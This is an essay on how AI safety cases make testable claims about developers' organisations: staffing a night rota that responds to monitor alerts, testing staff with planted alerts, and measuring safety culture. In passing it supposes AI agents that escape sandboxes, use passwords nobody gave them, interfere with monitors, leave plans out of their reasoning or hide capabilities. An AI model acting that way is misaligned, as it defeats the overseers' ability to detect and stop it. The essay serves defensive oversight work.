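The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the Tempe crash and found that the operator supposed to be supervising the car had been looking at her phone. It also found that Uber's unit had assessed risks inadequately, overseen its operators poorly and lacked adequate means of dealing with their complacency about automation. The board attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. Each could have been the subject of a testable claim before the crash. For example, an auditor could check within a day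 whether managers watch a sample of every operator's in-car video each week.

With a separate branch, one person can be responsible for the organisational claims, and a specialist can review them together. The developer can reuse much of the branch for its next model. Shared weaknesses, such as the same four engineers covering everything, are also easier to see. But nothing forces the writer to connect the branch to the technical claims that depend on it, so she can fill it with training courses and survey results that no test result relies on.

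The writer can avoid this by attaching organisational side-claims, such as the one about when the evaluators stopped, to each technical claim. If a side-claim proves false, readers can see which result to stop trusting.

But a case with 40 technical claims and three organisational side-claims on each has 120 side-claims. If 30 of these depend on the same four engineers, a reader may never notice that they are the same people. When one of the engineers changes jobs, somebody has to correct all 30 side-claims and will probably miss a few.

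A third layout keeps the main argument about risk and puts the reasons for trusting it in a separate confidence argument. Habli and colleagues do this with assurance claim points, which are small black squares on the links of a diagram. One square, for instance, marks the step where the writer assumes that the team has identified every hazardous scenario, and it points to an argument about how people generated, reviewed and updated the scenarios. The main argument stays short, and a reviewer who doubts a step knows where to look. This layout also fits the calculation by Ord and colleagues in the previous section, which separates the chance that the argument is flawed from the risk if it is sound.

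Some readers will never open the confidence argument, though, and it is the wrong place for claims about some people's work. A careless evaluator leaves the model exactly as dangerous as before but gives the developer less reason to believe the test result. If the engineer on call is asleep, however, the system itself is less safe, because she is one of the safeguards. A claim about her therefore belongs in the main argument, just as a claim about a filter does.

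It is probably best to put claims about people who act as safeguards in the main argument, where the technical argument relies on them, and claims about people who produce or review evidence in the confidence argument. The writer states each claim once and refers to it wherever another part of the case depends on it, so that a reader can count how many parts depend on the same few people.

### What AI safety cases claim about the developer

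Habli and colleagues call their structure the BIG argument, for balanced, integrated and grounded. Its top level is an ethics argument that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. This depends on a system argument about the product in its setting, such as an autonomous ship on a busy ferry route. The system argument in turn depends on arguments about the AI models inside the product, which take one form for single-purpose models and another for general-purpose models.

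Habli and colleagues treat organisations mainly as places where people use AI. They note that staffing levels on the ferry affect whether people can support its autonomous functions, and warn that staff cannot oversee an AI system if their workplace makes them afraid to disagree with it. For general-purpose models, the argument is that the model cannot cause unacceptable outcomes or that controls reduce the risk, and the evidence comes from evaluations, audits and red teams. None of the four sub-arguments is about the culture or competence of the company that trained the model.

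A developer can still use the structure for this purpose if it treats its own organisation as the setting where the AI is used. When it runs agents on its own research computers, it both builds and operates the system, so the questions that Habli and colleagues ask about a ferry's staffing also apply to the developer's night rota.

OpenAI has published more specific organisational rules. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), the company argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. One of the document's three headings is operational guidelines, so it at least addresses the organisation.

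*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press account by 卜, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. Under the guidelines, someone who did not help the training team draft the safety case writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the case and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team must respond to it. Senior leaders then review the case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI makes safety part of performance reviews. Auditors get enough access to check the case. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security hole, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect.

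These are good rules, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them. But a rule cannot serve as a claim, because staff can break it without making it false. "Each reviewer can veto the run" describes a power. A corresponding claim would be that, from January to June, every reviewer will read the dissent report before approving a run and no run will start over a reviewer's objection. If a reviewer approved even one run without reading the report, the claim would be false.

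The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the veto is too concentrated at one level of management and would extend it to the board and the technical staff. All three kinds of reviewer work close to the top of the same company, and one commercial decision could put pressure on all of them at once. Technical staff work there too, but more of them have seen the logs. Thezvi thinks the full list would be far better than current practice but still not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

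Neither account of the guidelines lists a requirement that responders can tell a genuine alert from a false one, or that somebody who stops a costly run will not suffer for it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also reports that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the internal or external deployment of a model. A writer therefore cannot assume that a claim based on them also holds for agents that employees use in their daily work.

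By November, OpenAI required every research job involving agents to be linked to an approved safety case. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes Control Room, the system that checks whether each research job is authorised before a model may produce output for it. The requirement makes safety cases harder to skip, but it could also turn approval into a box that people tick to start work. A developer with such a system needs a claim about the approval process, covering who approves a case, how long they spend on it and what happens when they refuse.

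Apollo Research is sending six people into OpenAI for four months to assess four claims from other parts of the company's argument, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A single transcript could disprove the third, which makes it a better claim than most that companies make about themselves. None of the four is about staff, but even if Apollo confirms that subversion would be detectable, someone at OpenAI still has to be available to deal with it.

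### The claim tree for the alerts

The invented developer's organisational claim about alerts covers what people do after the monitor detects a dangerous action. Whether the monitor detects it is a technical question. The developer defines a priority alert as one about an agent that leaves its sandbox, uses a password nobody gave it or interferes with the monitor. Its security staff think the fastest serious harm would take about an hour from the alert, so they allow half an hour for the response.

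The first draft of the repaired claim reads: "From January to June, whenever the monitor raises a genuine priority alert about an agent on our research computers, at any hour, the engineer on call will stop the agent within 30 minutes." The developer then divides this claim into five branches, each with a defeater and a claim covering the same period.

| Branch | Claim | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reach a person | The engineer on call will open every priority alert within 5 minutes, at any hour. | After a reorganisation, the system pages somebody who has left the rota. |
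| That person can judge them | Any engineer on the rota, working alone at night, will recognise at least 19 of every 20 genuine alerts within 15 minutes of opening them. | Engineers rely on the agent's written reasoning, and a dangerous agent leaves its plan out of it. |
| That person will report them | An engineer who thinks an alert is genuine will log it as genuine and tell the incident lead within 5 minutes, even if a senior colleague owns the run. | Engineers log awkward alerts as monitor errors. |
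| That person can stop the run | The engineer will stop the run within another 5 minutes without asking permission. | The rules let engineers stop a run, but in practice they ring the head of research first. |
| The company does not penalise stopping | Nobody who stops a run in good faith will lose pay, promotion or interesting work because of it, even if the alert was false. | Nobody has yet stopped an expensive run, so the company has had no occasion to penalise anyone. |

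Each defeater can be true even when the evidence for the claim is good. For example, the paging system may have passed every test in November, before the reorganisation. The rule that lets engineers stop a run may be in the handbook, signed by the chief executive.

OpenAI's public figures are relevant to two of the branches. In September 2026 a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfiguration. Business Today reports that the monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This supports a claim that alerts reach people, but it is only one incident and doesn't show how often responders judge alerts correctly. For stopping a run, Raj gives a maximum of 35 seconds from the instruction until the model can produce no more output. If the invented developer's system were equally fast, the engineer could spend nearly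 all of the 5 minutes trying to reach the head of research.

The tree also reveals a mistake in the draft. The top claim covers every genuine alert, but the second branch allows engineers to miss 1 in 20, so "whenever" cannot be right. If each of the first four steps succeeds for 95% of the genuine alerts that get that far, the share that people stop in time is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

Nearly one in five would get through. To stop 95% of them, the developer would need each step to succeed almost 99% of the time. It could improve the steps, weaken the top claim, or have a second engineer check every alert the first dismisses. The second engineer would help less than calculated if both engineers learned from the same examples and look for the same signs.

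Sometimes the developer can remove a reliance on people altogether. If a run pauses automatically when nobody opens the alert, as OpenAI proposes for unacknowledged alerts, then an engineer who sleeps through an alert wastes computer time but no longer leaves a dangerous agent running. If the other three steps still each succeed 95% of the time, the agent is now stopped in time for about 86% of genuine alerts. The developer then has to watch for engineers who open alerts just to keep their colleagues' runs going.

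The fifth branch affects three steps in the half-hour rather than adding another. It influences whether an engineer takes a doubtful alert seriously, logs it honestly and stops the run. Suppose fear of blame lowers the success rate of each of these steps from 95% to 85%. Without the automatic pause, the share of genuine alerts for which people stop the run in time then falls from 81% to about 58%. The writer should therefore link the fifth branch's claim to the branches for all three steps, so that a reviewer who finds it false knows to be less confident in each.

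The developer should also extend this claim to the end of the next full round of reviews and promotions. An engineer who is penalised for stopping a run in June may not find out until the promotion round in December, so a claim that ends in June could be true of everybody even if penalties followed later.

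## Gathering evidence that staff are competent

The invented developer claims that any engineer on its night rota will recognise at least 19 of every 20 genuine alerts. Its evidence is that each engineer has a computing degree and a certificate from a two-day course on the monitor, and that most have worked on the rota for a year. Nobody has checked whether the engineers can actually recognise genuine alerts. An engineer with this training and experience could still accept an agent's plausible explanation, at three in the morning, of why it needed somebody else's password, and close the alert.

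### Whose competence the case depends on

A safety case for a frontier model normally depends on people in at least five roles.

| Role | Task | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Get as much out of the model as an attacker could, and notice when a test has gone wrong | The model gets a low score. Later, outsiders or users get much more out of it. |
| Monitoring staff | Tell dangerous actions from harmless ones at the pace at which alerts arrive | A search of the logs finds genuine alerts that somebody closed as false. |
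| Incident responders | Stop the agent and find everything it touched | The agent carries on through a second account after the team has declared the incident over. |
| People who approve training and release | Understand the case well enough to see where it is weak | They cannot explain which claim worries them most, or what would make them refuse. |
| Authors of the safety case | Describe the system and the evidence accurately, including the unfavourable parts | The engineers who run the system do not recognise it from the description. |

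Mistakes in incident response usually become obvious within days, but a bad evaluation can be mistaken for evidence of safety because it can give a dangerous model the same low score as a harmless one. Similarly, *Training and Assuring Personnel Competence* (2022), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), includes directors, designers and safety case authors among the people who must be competent, because their mistakes can introduce "latent technical or organisational weaknesses". A developer that tests only its on-call incident responders leaves out its evaluators and covers only the staff whose mistakes it would probably have discovered anyway.

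Outside reviewers need competence too, and the IET's *competency framework for independent safety assessors* counts the ability to stay independent as part of it.

### What nuclear and industrial regulators require

Licence Condition 12 requires British nuclear operators to ensure that only "suitably qualified and experienced persons" (SQEP) do work that could affect safety on their sites. ONR's inspectors look at how an operator assesses its staff, rather than examining staff directly as some countries' regulators do.

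ONR expects that assessment to be valid, objective and reliable. A valid assessment reasonably indicates how someone will perform on the job. A written exam may fairly test whether a trainee understands heat transfer, but not whether they can operate a remote manipulator arm. An objective assessment depends as little as possible on the assessor's judgement, and a reliable one would give the same result if repeated. ONR also prefers assessors who did not train the person, and wants operators to repeat the assessment because people forget, take short cuts and miss changes to the plant.

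Managers can limit staff to tasks they have shown they can do. In ONR's example, an instrumentation engineer may work on most instruments but not on the guard lines, which are part of a reactor's protection system. An AI developer could likewise let an engineer handle alerts about sandbox escapes but not alerts about an agent interfering with the monitor.

An organisation needs enough competent people to fill its safety roles. Nuclear operators therefore keep a "nuclear baseline", which ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) describes as a formal expression of the "people safety case". The operator lists every role that could affect nuclear safety, explains how many competent people it needs to fill those roles, and compares this with the number it has. If there is a gap, the operator needs a credible plan for filling it and a contingency plan for the meantime. One person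 may hold several roles if she has time, but she may not both run an activity and oversee it.

Operators also allow for leave, sickness and training with a "utilisation factor", the proportion of the time that a person is available. The invented developer can do the same for its rota. A week has 168 hours. With a utilisation factor of 80%, an engineer on a 40-hour week is available for 32 of them, so keeping one engineer awake at the monitor at all times takes

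168 ÷ 32 = 5.25

or six people in practice. If the engineers also spend half their available time tuning filters, each has only 16 hours for the monitor and the developer needs eleven. A company where four engineers do everything could send all four on every course available and still leave the monitor unattended for part of the week, or attended by somebody exhausted.

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that people rely on for safety, such as the emergency shutdown on a gas platform. *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007), guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive and two professional bodies, quotes the standard's competence clause at the time, which said that everyone involved, including managers, should have "the appropriate training, technical knowledge, experience and qualifications relevant to the specific duties" of their job. A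 draft revision would make this recommendation a requirement. Generowicz (2013), in *Competency Based Assessment in Functional Safety*, quotes later wording, under which people must have "appropriate competence" for their duties and there must be "continued assessment of competence". He points out that the standard does not specify how to define or assess competence.

Staff only have to be competent for their "specific duties". According to The 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines*, not everyone has to be an expert in functional safety, and someone whose job is to install a pressure transmitter has to be competent to install one. But a general reputation for skill is not enough. HSE gives the example of a programmer who is competent to write software for a car's engine but may not know how a computer-controlled suspension can fail. Until he does, he is not fully competent to write software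 for one. Similarly, an evaluator who is very good at measuring whether a model can write code may not yet be fully competent to measure whether it could help somebody make a pathogen.

### What AI rules ask for

In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU Code of Practice, signatories promise evaluation teams that "combine technical expertise with relevant domain knowledge of the systemic risk". The chapter gives three examples of suitable qualifications. One is a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent research or engineering experience. Another is having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is either peer-reviewed or widely used. The last is three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is too new, equivalent experience from study or from a field with transferable knowledge.

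None of these qualifications shows that a person can do the evaluation in question. The candid team in the first section could not read its own logs, yet all its members might have had PhDs. The qualifications are only "indicative", though, so a developer can offer better evidence.

The Code's list of resources is more demanding. Evaluators should have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and to relevant training data and past results. They also need enough time, and the European Commission considers "at least 20 business days" appropriate for most risks and methods. Finally, they should have enough computing power, colleagues and engineering support, including help finding bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. A reviewer can check much of this from calendars and access logs. For example, if a team received the final model on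 the 3rd and reported on the 12th, the reviewer has reason to doubt the result without assessing anyone's skill.

Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or they cannot find any. Signatories who cannot find any must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Signatories may accept outside evaluators' own assurance that the evaluators have enough staff. This is weak evidence, so a developer writing a safety case should ask for the names of those staff and their hours.

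For other people with responsibility for systemic risk, the Code's measure on resources covers staff, money, information and computing power, in amounts appropriate to the risk, but it does not set qualifications for those people. The invented developer would therefore have to write its own standard for its night engineers.

ISO 42001, the AI management standard mentioned earlier, has a broader but less detailed clause. An organisation must determine what competence people need for work that affects its AI performance and ensure that they have it through education, training or experience. It must also check that any steps it takes to fill gaps have worked, and keep documents as evidence. A reviewer can infer from a certificate under this standard that a company has a process for managing competence, but not that the engineer on call would recognise an alert.

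### Which evidence deserves most weight

Degrees and training records deserve the least weight as evidence of competence. They are easy to collect, which is probably why safety cases contain so many of them. Generowicz compared the main professional qualifications in functional safety and concluded that none of them measures competence. One was a three-day course with an exam on the fourth day, open to engineers with at least three years' experience in the field. An exam can test whether a candidate can calculate a failure probability, but it cannot practicably test whether he can judge how far to trust the failure data or work out how a change to the system affects its safety. HSE's *Why is competence important?* lists poor management of competence as a contributor to the disasters at Esso's Longford gas plant and BP's Texas City refinery, and states that training alone is not sufficient.

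Experience is better evidence, because it shows that someone has done the work, but it doesn't always show that they do it well. An engineer who has dismissed 400 alerts in a year without learning whether any of them was genuine may still be unable to recognise a genuine one. HSE also warns that competent people can drift into bad habits in routine work and stop noticing their own limits. A reviewer should therefore ask what feedback staff received on their work.

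A senior colleague who watches an engineer work can learn things a CV doesn't show, such as whether she opens the raw logs or only the agent's summary. ONR wants close supervision to continue until people are demonstrably competent. But when genuine alerts are rare, the colleague could watch for ten nights without seeing one, and most people are more careful when a senior colleague is watching.

Unannounced drills let a developer test how staff respond to a rare event. For example, a test agent might leave its sandbox at four on a Sunday morning and start using a second account. The developer learns whether the pager works, whether anyone answers, and whether the responders find the second account. Nuclear operators have to rehearse their emergency arrangements at intervals that ONR can set. However, realistic drills are expensive, so a company may hold only three or four a year, and four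 successes are little evidence of how likely staff are to fail the next one.

Planted faults are smaller and need fewer resources, so a developer can use enough of them to estimate a success rate. Somebody inserts a problem with a known answer into the normal flow of work and records whether the person responsible finds it. The method suits roles whose failures are hardest to see. A developer can give evaluators a testing tool that cuts the model off halfway, or a model that colleagues have trained to hide a skill. It can give the people who approve a release a draft safety case with a missing step, alongside the tests of understanding that Barrett and colleagues propose. To test the people who write the safety case, it can put an unfavourable result in the evidence folder and check whether they include it.

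This ranking is for evidence about a specific task, and a reviewer should not apply it mechanically. For incident responders, a full drill is better evidence than a set of planted faults, because much of their job is coordinating with each other under pressure. Weaker kinds of evidence can still be useful. CVs alone can reveal an important gap, such as a team evaluating biological risk in which nobody has any training in biology.

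### Testing the night rota with planted alerts

Over two months, a security engineer who is not on the rota plants 20 dangerous actions. She bases them on past incidents, changes the details and runs them in dummy jobs, so that the monitor raises each alert itself and pages the on-call engineer. An action counts as caught if the on-call engineer marks its alert as genuine within 15 minutes of opening it. The security engineer also plants 20 harmless actions that look suspicious, to count false alarms.

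The engineers catch 17 of the 20 dangerous ones, or 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 62% to about 97%. If the true rate were 62%, they would catch 17 or more in only about one test in 40, and if it were 97%, they would catch 17 or fewer about as rarely.

The developer's claim needs a rate of 95%, which is inside the interval. Engineers who really did recognise 95% of alerts would catch 17 or fewer in about one test in 13, so the result counts against the claim without refuting it. The developer cannot present it as support either. In fact, no score on 20 alerts could have given much support, since even 20 out of 20 has an interval that goes down to about 83%. If the true rate were exactly 95%, the chance of catching 59 in a row would be

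0.95^59 ≈ 0.05

so a developer that wants 95% confidence that the rate is at least 95% needs 59 catches without a miss, or 92 out of 93.

The total can also hide the most important result. Suppose four engineers each received five of the dangerous alerts, and three caught all five while the fourth caught two. The claim is about *any* engineer on the rota, working alone. If all four met the standard, at least one of them would score two or lower in only about one test in 200. The individual scores therefore come close to refuting the claim, even though the pooled score is compatible with it. The developer should take the fourth engineer off solo nights and find out what she missed.

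Testing each of the four engineers on 59 alerts would take 236 alerts, too many to plant in live work. The developer could run most of them as replays in a training room and plant a smaller number at night to check that the scores agree. Nuclear operators rely on simulators for the same reason, and ONR says the European regulators' standard is for control room staff to spend at least five days a year on one. ONR also warns that a simulator has limited benefit if trainees learn to operate the simulator but not the plant.

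A good score is also limited evidence of competence, because the security engineer can plant only the faults she can think of. If she and the staff on the rota learned from the same few incidents, the test mostly measures whether the staff remember those incidents. Someone who has not seen the training material should design some of the faults, and the developer should report results for familiar and unfamiliar faults separately.

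Staff may also know that they are being tested. Even without knowing the date of a test, they could recognise the planted alerts if every one comes from a job with a dull name and no owner. After each planted alert, the developer can ask engineers whether they had guessed it was a test, and exclude it from the score if they had.

Planting also makes dangerous alerts more frequent. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rarer, so engineers who see a planted alert every few nights may be more watchful than engineers who see a genuine one twice a year. One solution is to keep planting alerts permanently, so that the test conditions become the normal conditions of the job. Airports do something similar when their X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real luggage. The danger is that an engineer will mistake a real escape for another test,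 so she has to stop the run before she learns whether the alert was planted.

Even a well-designed test of this kind measures only whether engineers recognise a problem. No launch depends on a dummy job, so an engineer who catches every planted alert might still hesitate to act on a real one if doing so would stop a vice-president's training run.

### Where nobody has long experience

Experience of monitoring AI agents goes out of date faster than experience of operating a nuclear plant. Even the most experienced engineer may have learned the job on much weaker agents than the ones she now watches. In a nuclear plant, the reactor an operator learned on may still be running when he retires. The EU Code deals with this by accepting experience from neighbouring fields, which is reasonable for hiring. But when that experience is used as evidence in a safety case, the reviewer has to guess how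 much of it transfers.

The nuclear industry faces a smaller version of the problem whenever it opens a new kind of plant. When there is no operating experience, ONR accepts that operators will rely more on expert judgement, simulation and desk-top exercises to work out what competence a role needs. A public inquiry required the Sizewell B simulator to be available for training a year before the reactor started up. An AI developer could similarly have its staff practise on recordings of a new model's behaviour in a closed environment before giving the model access to the company's research computers. OpenAI has already replayed the Hugging Face incident through its monitoring system, and a developer could show its staff the same kind of replay.

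The timing of reassessment should also depend partly on how much the task and the equipment have changed, as ONR wants. For the alert claim, this means testing the engineers again whenever the developer introduces a substantially more capable agent, even if they passed the previous month. If a claim for January to June rests on an autumn test and the developer changes models in February, the test may no longer support the claim.

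### What it means to supervise an AI agent

Staff at AI companies now have to check a lot of work done by AI agents, and how well they can check it depends heavily on pace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one code change in 50 is faulty, and that a reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each change finds 90% of the faulty ones. In an eight-hour day she checks 24 changes, so she misses about one faulty change every 21 working days. Agents then raise the output to 96 changes a day. She now has five minutes for each and finds only half of the faulty ones, so she misses about one a day. Output has quadrupled and undetected faults have increased 20-fold, although her skill has not changed. A claim about her competence therefore has to state how much work she reviews. The developer also has to measure her success rate at that volume, by planting faults among the agents' real output, because a rate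 measured at another company, with another model or at another pace may not apply.

It is harder to decide whether someone supervising an AI agent must be able to do the work herself. ONR's rules on contractors are a useful comparison, because contractors sometimes have skills that the plant's own staff lack. The operator must still be an "intelligent customer", able to recognise when work is needed, specify it, set suitable standards, supervise it, and judge whether to accept the result. ONR adds that the operator must "own the outputs". By this standard, someone can supervise an agent without being able to do its work as well, if she can decide in advance what would count as a good result and tell whether the agent has produced one.

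The comparison probably makes AI supervision look more reliable than it is, though. A nuclear operator can audit a contractor's training and assess its staff directly. Contractors also rarely try to deceive the person checking their work, whereas a safety case may have to allow for an AI agent that does. And agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake, so clean results from ten agents can be much weaker evidence than ten independent checks.

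HSE's list of what makes a person competent includes appreciating their own limitations and being willing to point them out. This may be the most important item for a supervisor of AI agents, because some of the work will be beyond her. A competent supervisor sends that work back or escalates it instead of approving it because the summary reads well. A developer can test for this by planting a few items that nobody could judge from the material provided. The right answer to those is "I can't tell", and a supervisor who confidently accepts or rejects them fails the test.

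Supervisors increasingly use AI to help check an agent's work. The claim of competence then covers the supervisor and the AI assistant together, so the developer should test them together. It should also test what the supervisor catches when the assistant is wrong, particularly if the assistant and the agent are built on the same model and could miss the same fault.

### Hiring from aviation and nuclear power

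AI companies that lack experienced people could hire them from other industries. People Matters reports that David Robinson, whose resignation from OpenAI was mentioned in the previous section, wants frontier labs to run "like nuclear power plants or busy airports". A company would probably have to recruit some of the people who run those plants and airports to do that.

The main objection is that older industries' methods may not transfer to frontier AI. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that these industries improved their safety practices gradually by learning from accidents, and give four reasons why this may not be enough for frontier AI. Some harms could be irreversible, leaving no chance to learn from them. Capabilities may improve quickly and unpredictably, before adequate safeguards exist. Unlike industrial equipment,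 a model might conceal what it can do or get around restrictions. Developers could also face strong competitive pressure to put speed before safety.

These reasons against hiring are not equally strong. Competitive pressure is a reason to hire people who are used to resisting it. ONR expects operators to train staff for every fault and accident condition in the safety case, including severe ones, so nuclear engineers also prepare for accidents that have not yet happened. Concealment is a more serious problem, because experts in reactor safety have had no reason to learn how to detect a system that behaves better during inspections.

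Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, and the results suggest where outside experience would help most. On risk governance, the median company scored 20%, but a company that adopted its peers' best commitment on each criterion would score 75%. On risk analysis and evaluation, the median was 17%, and a company that did the same would score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, while risk analysis for frontier AI may need practices that people are still developing. The scores cover written commitments, not what the companies do, and other explanations for the difference are possible.

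Nuclear experience fits the tasks in this section fairly well. Someone who has managed a nuclear baseline could work out within a week that four engineers cannot cover the rota. She would also know how to run an unannounced drill and keep assessors separate from trainers. She should not decide whether an agent's written reasoning is honest, at least not in her first year. HSE's example of the engine programmer applies to her too, and the developer should assess her on the AI tasks it gives her before counting her nuclear experience as evidence that she can do them.

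## Gathering evidence about safety culture

Planted alerts cannot test the hypothetical developer's claim that an engineer who thinks an alert is genuine will log it as genuine and tell the incident lead within five minutes. Rules and rewards affect whether she does this, and so does safety culture, including what her colleagues usually do with awkward alerts and what she has seen happen to people who reported them.

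### What there is to measure

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced the term "safety culture" after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Its 1991 report *Safety Culture*, usually called INSAG-4, defines the term as the characteristics of an organisation and the attitudes of its people that together ensure that safety issues, as an overriding priority, get the attention their significance warrants.

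A reviewer can apply this definition by ranking last year's safety issues by seriousness, ranking them again by how much time engineers and managers spent on each, and comparing the two lists. If a customer's complaint about refusals took up 40 hours and an agent's attempt to switch off its monitor took up two, the issues did not receive attention in proportion to their significance, even if everyone at the company sincerely believes that safety comes first.

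In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the British psychologist James Reason divided a good safety culture into four parts. In a reporting culture, people report mistakes and close calls, including their own. They are unlikely to do so unless the culture is also just, meaning they trust the company to tell honest mistakes from reckless ones and punish only the reckless ones. A flexible culture lets the person who knows most about an emergency take charge of it, even if that person is junior. In a learning culture, the company draws the right conclusions from reports and changes how it works. Reason thought managers could build such a culture by introducing the right practices. If so, a developer can collect evidence on each part: how many reports staff file, what happened to the last three people who admitted a mistake, who made the decisions in the last emergency, and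 what changed afterwards.

In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), the sociologist Susan Silbey argued that people who write about safety culture tend to treat it as a cause of accidents or a tool for preventing them, and neglect power and conflicting interests inside the organisation. Blaming an accident on culture can then shift attention from the managers who set the budget to the workers' attitudes. On this view, a new speak-up campaign is evidence that managers want something to change, but not that it has changed. The reviewer has to find out what people do. She should start with those who have the least power, such as contractors on the night rota, because their experience may be quite unlike that of the campaign's designers.

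Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who has studied industrial disasters, argues in *Organising for Safety* (2019) that structure creates culture. Safety specialists who report to the manager whose project they are checking learn to defer to that manager, whereas they can risk being unpopular if they report through their own line to the top of the company. The European Union Agency for Railways (2022) also includes organisational structures in its model of safety culture, along with competence management, managers' use of incentives, trust and openness. A reviewer who agrees with Hopkins starts with the organisation chart and asks who appoints the safety staff, sets their budget and reads their reports.

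It probably makes sense for a safety case to start with reporting lines, as Hopkins does, because they are easy to check and hard to fake. But people can bypass them even when the organisation chart is accurate. For example, engineers who have permission to stop a run may still call the head of research first. The developer therefore also needs evidence about how people behave. Many companies begin with a survey, which collects opinions rather than evidence of behaviour.

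### What a survey can find

*Safety Culture*, by Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, distinguishes culture from climate. Culture is an organisation's overall safety values and behaviour, while climate is the value that people perceive it to place on safety at a particular time. A questionnaire mainly measures climate, so the answers can change after one alarming incident or one good speech even if habits stay the same.

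The Flight Safety Foundation describes a well-developed safety culture survey from Eurocontrol, the body that coordinates air traffic across Europe. Staff respond to about 55 statements on a five-point scale from strongly agree to strongly disagree. The survey has a general section for everyone, a section for people in operations and a space for comments. The statements cover up to 11 dimensions of culture, including management's commitment to safety, just culture and reporting, and the handling of risk. Responses are anonymous but include the respondent's role, so analysts can compare groups. If, for example, 95% of managers but only 60% of controllers think managers welcome bad news, the difference is more informative than the average.

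Surveys can uncover problems that a chief executive would probably not discover by asking directors or touring the building. *Safety Culture*, an article on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, gives the examples of staff who don't report incidents because they fear recriminations, staff who take risks because they think they are supposed to, and groups that don't share information because they distrust each other.

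The wording of survey statements matters. A white paper on air traffic management from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, describes safety culture as essentially people's beliefs about how important safety is, including what they think their colleagues and leaders really believe. Almost everyone will agree with "Safety is important to me". A better statement is "If a colleague stopped a run and the alert turned out to be false, managers here would thank him", because an engineer can disagree with it without admitting anything about herself.

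A company can raise its score on a safety culture survey without changing its culture. Managers can hold the survey just after bonuses, leave out contractors or tell team leaders that a low score will mean a month of workshops. Staff may also give higher ratings if they doubt that the survey is anonymous. In a team of four, an engineer's role and location are usually enough to identify her.

Non-response can distort the result even if everyone who answers is honest. Suppose that the developer has 500 staff and asks whether they would feel able to object to a launch on safety grounds. Of the 300 who answer, 270 say yes, and the company announces that 90% of its staff feel able to object. But nobody knows what the other 200 think. If none of them feels able to object, the true share is

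270 ÷ 500 = 54%

and if all of them do, it is

(270 + 200) ÷ 500 = 94%

The true share could be anywhere between these figures. A margin of error would not capture this uncertainty, because it accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, and these 300 people chose to respond. Those who did not respond may have been busy, or they may have been afraid, and the survey was meant to measure that fear.

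The developer can narrow the range by persuading more people to answer. With 450 answers, 405 of them yes, the reported share would still be 90%, but the true share would have to be between 81% and 91%. It would take less work to have an outsider follow up a random 40 of the 200 who didn't answer. If all 40 respond and 24 say yes, the estimate for the whole company is 78%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 73% to 83%, which removes most of the original uncertainty.

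The company-wide share may also be the wrong figure for a safety case. The claim about alerts concerns the engineers on the rota, and other claims concern the evaluators. Suppose that 40 of the 300 respondents work in those two teams, and that 25 of the 30 who said no are among them. Then more than 60% of respondents in those teams do not feel able to object, even though 90% of respondents across the company do.

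The developer can make it safer for people to admit that they are afraid to object by randomising some of the answers. Each person tosses a coin in private. Anyone who gets heads answers "no, I would not feel able to object", and anyone who gets tails answers truthfully. Nobody can then infer from a "no" that the person is afraid. If 165 of 300 people answer no, about 150 of those answers come from the coin. The other 15 come from the roughly 150 people who answered truthfully, so about 10% are afraid. Randomising makes this estimate less precise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 21%, and this covers only the people who took part.

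A bad result deserves more weight than a good one, because fear mostly makes staff answer more favourably, and few people pretend to be afraid of their managers. If 40% of the staff on the rota say that they could not object, the developer should take its claim that staff can object out of the safety case until it has found out why. If 90% say that they could, the result is only weak support for the claim.

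### Whether surveys predict accidents

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared staff surveys from most US nuclear power sites with measures of how safely each site was running, both around the time of the survey and afterwards. Sites with better survey answers tended to be performing better at the time, but the link with later performance was less certain. This limits what surveys can contribute to a safety case, whose readers want to know about future safety. The link with current performance may arise because staff at a troubled plant know about its troubles and rate its culture lower as a result.

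In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, a meta-analysis of many earlier studies, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its climate predicted injuries. Climate did predict injuries to some extent, and the most robust predictor was whether staff thought that managers were committed to safety. Climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period. Most of this research is about workplace injuries such as falls and burns, which are common enough to count. A company can be good at preventing these and still be badly prepared for a rare catastrophe.

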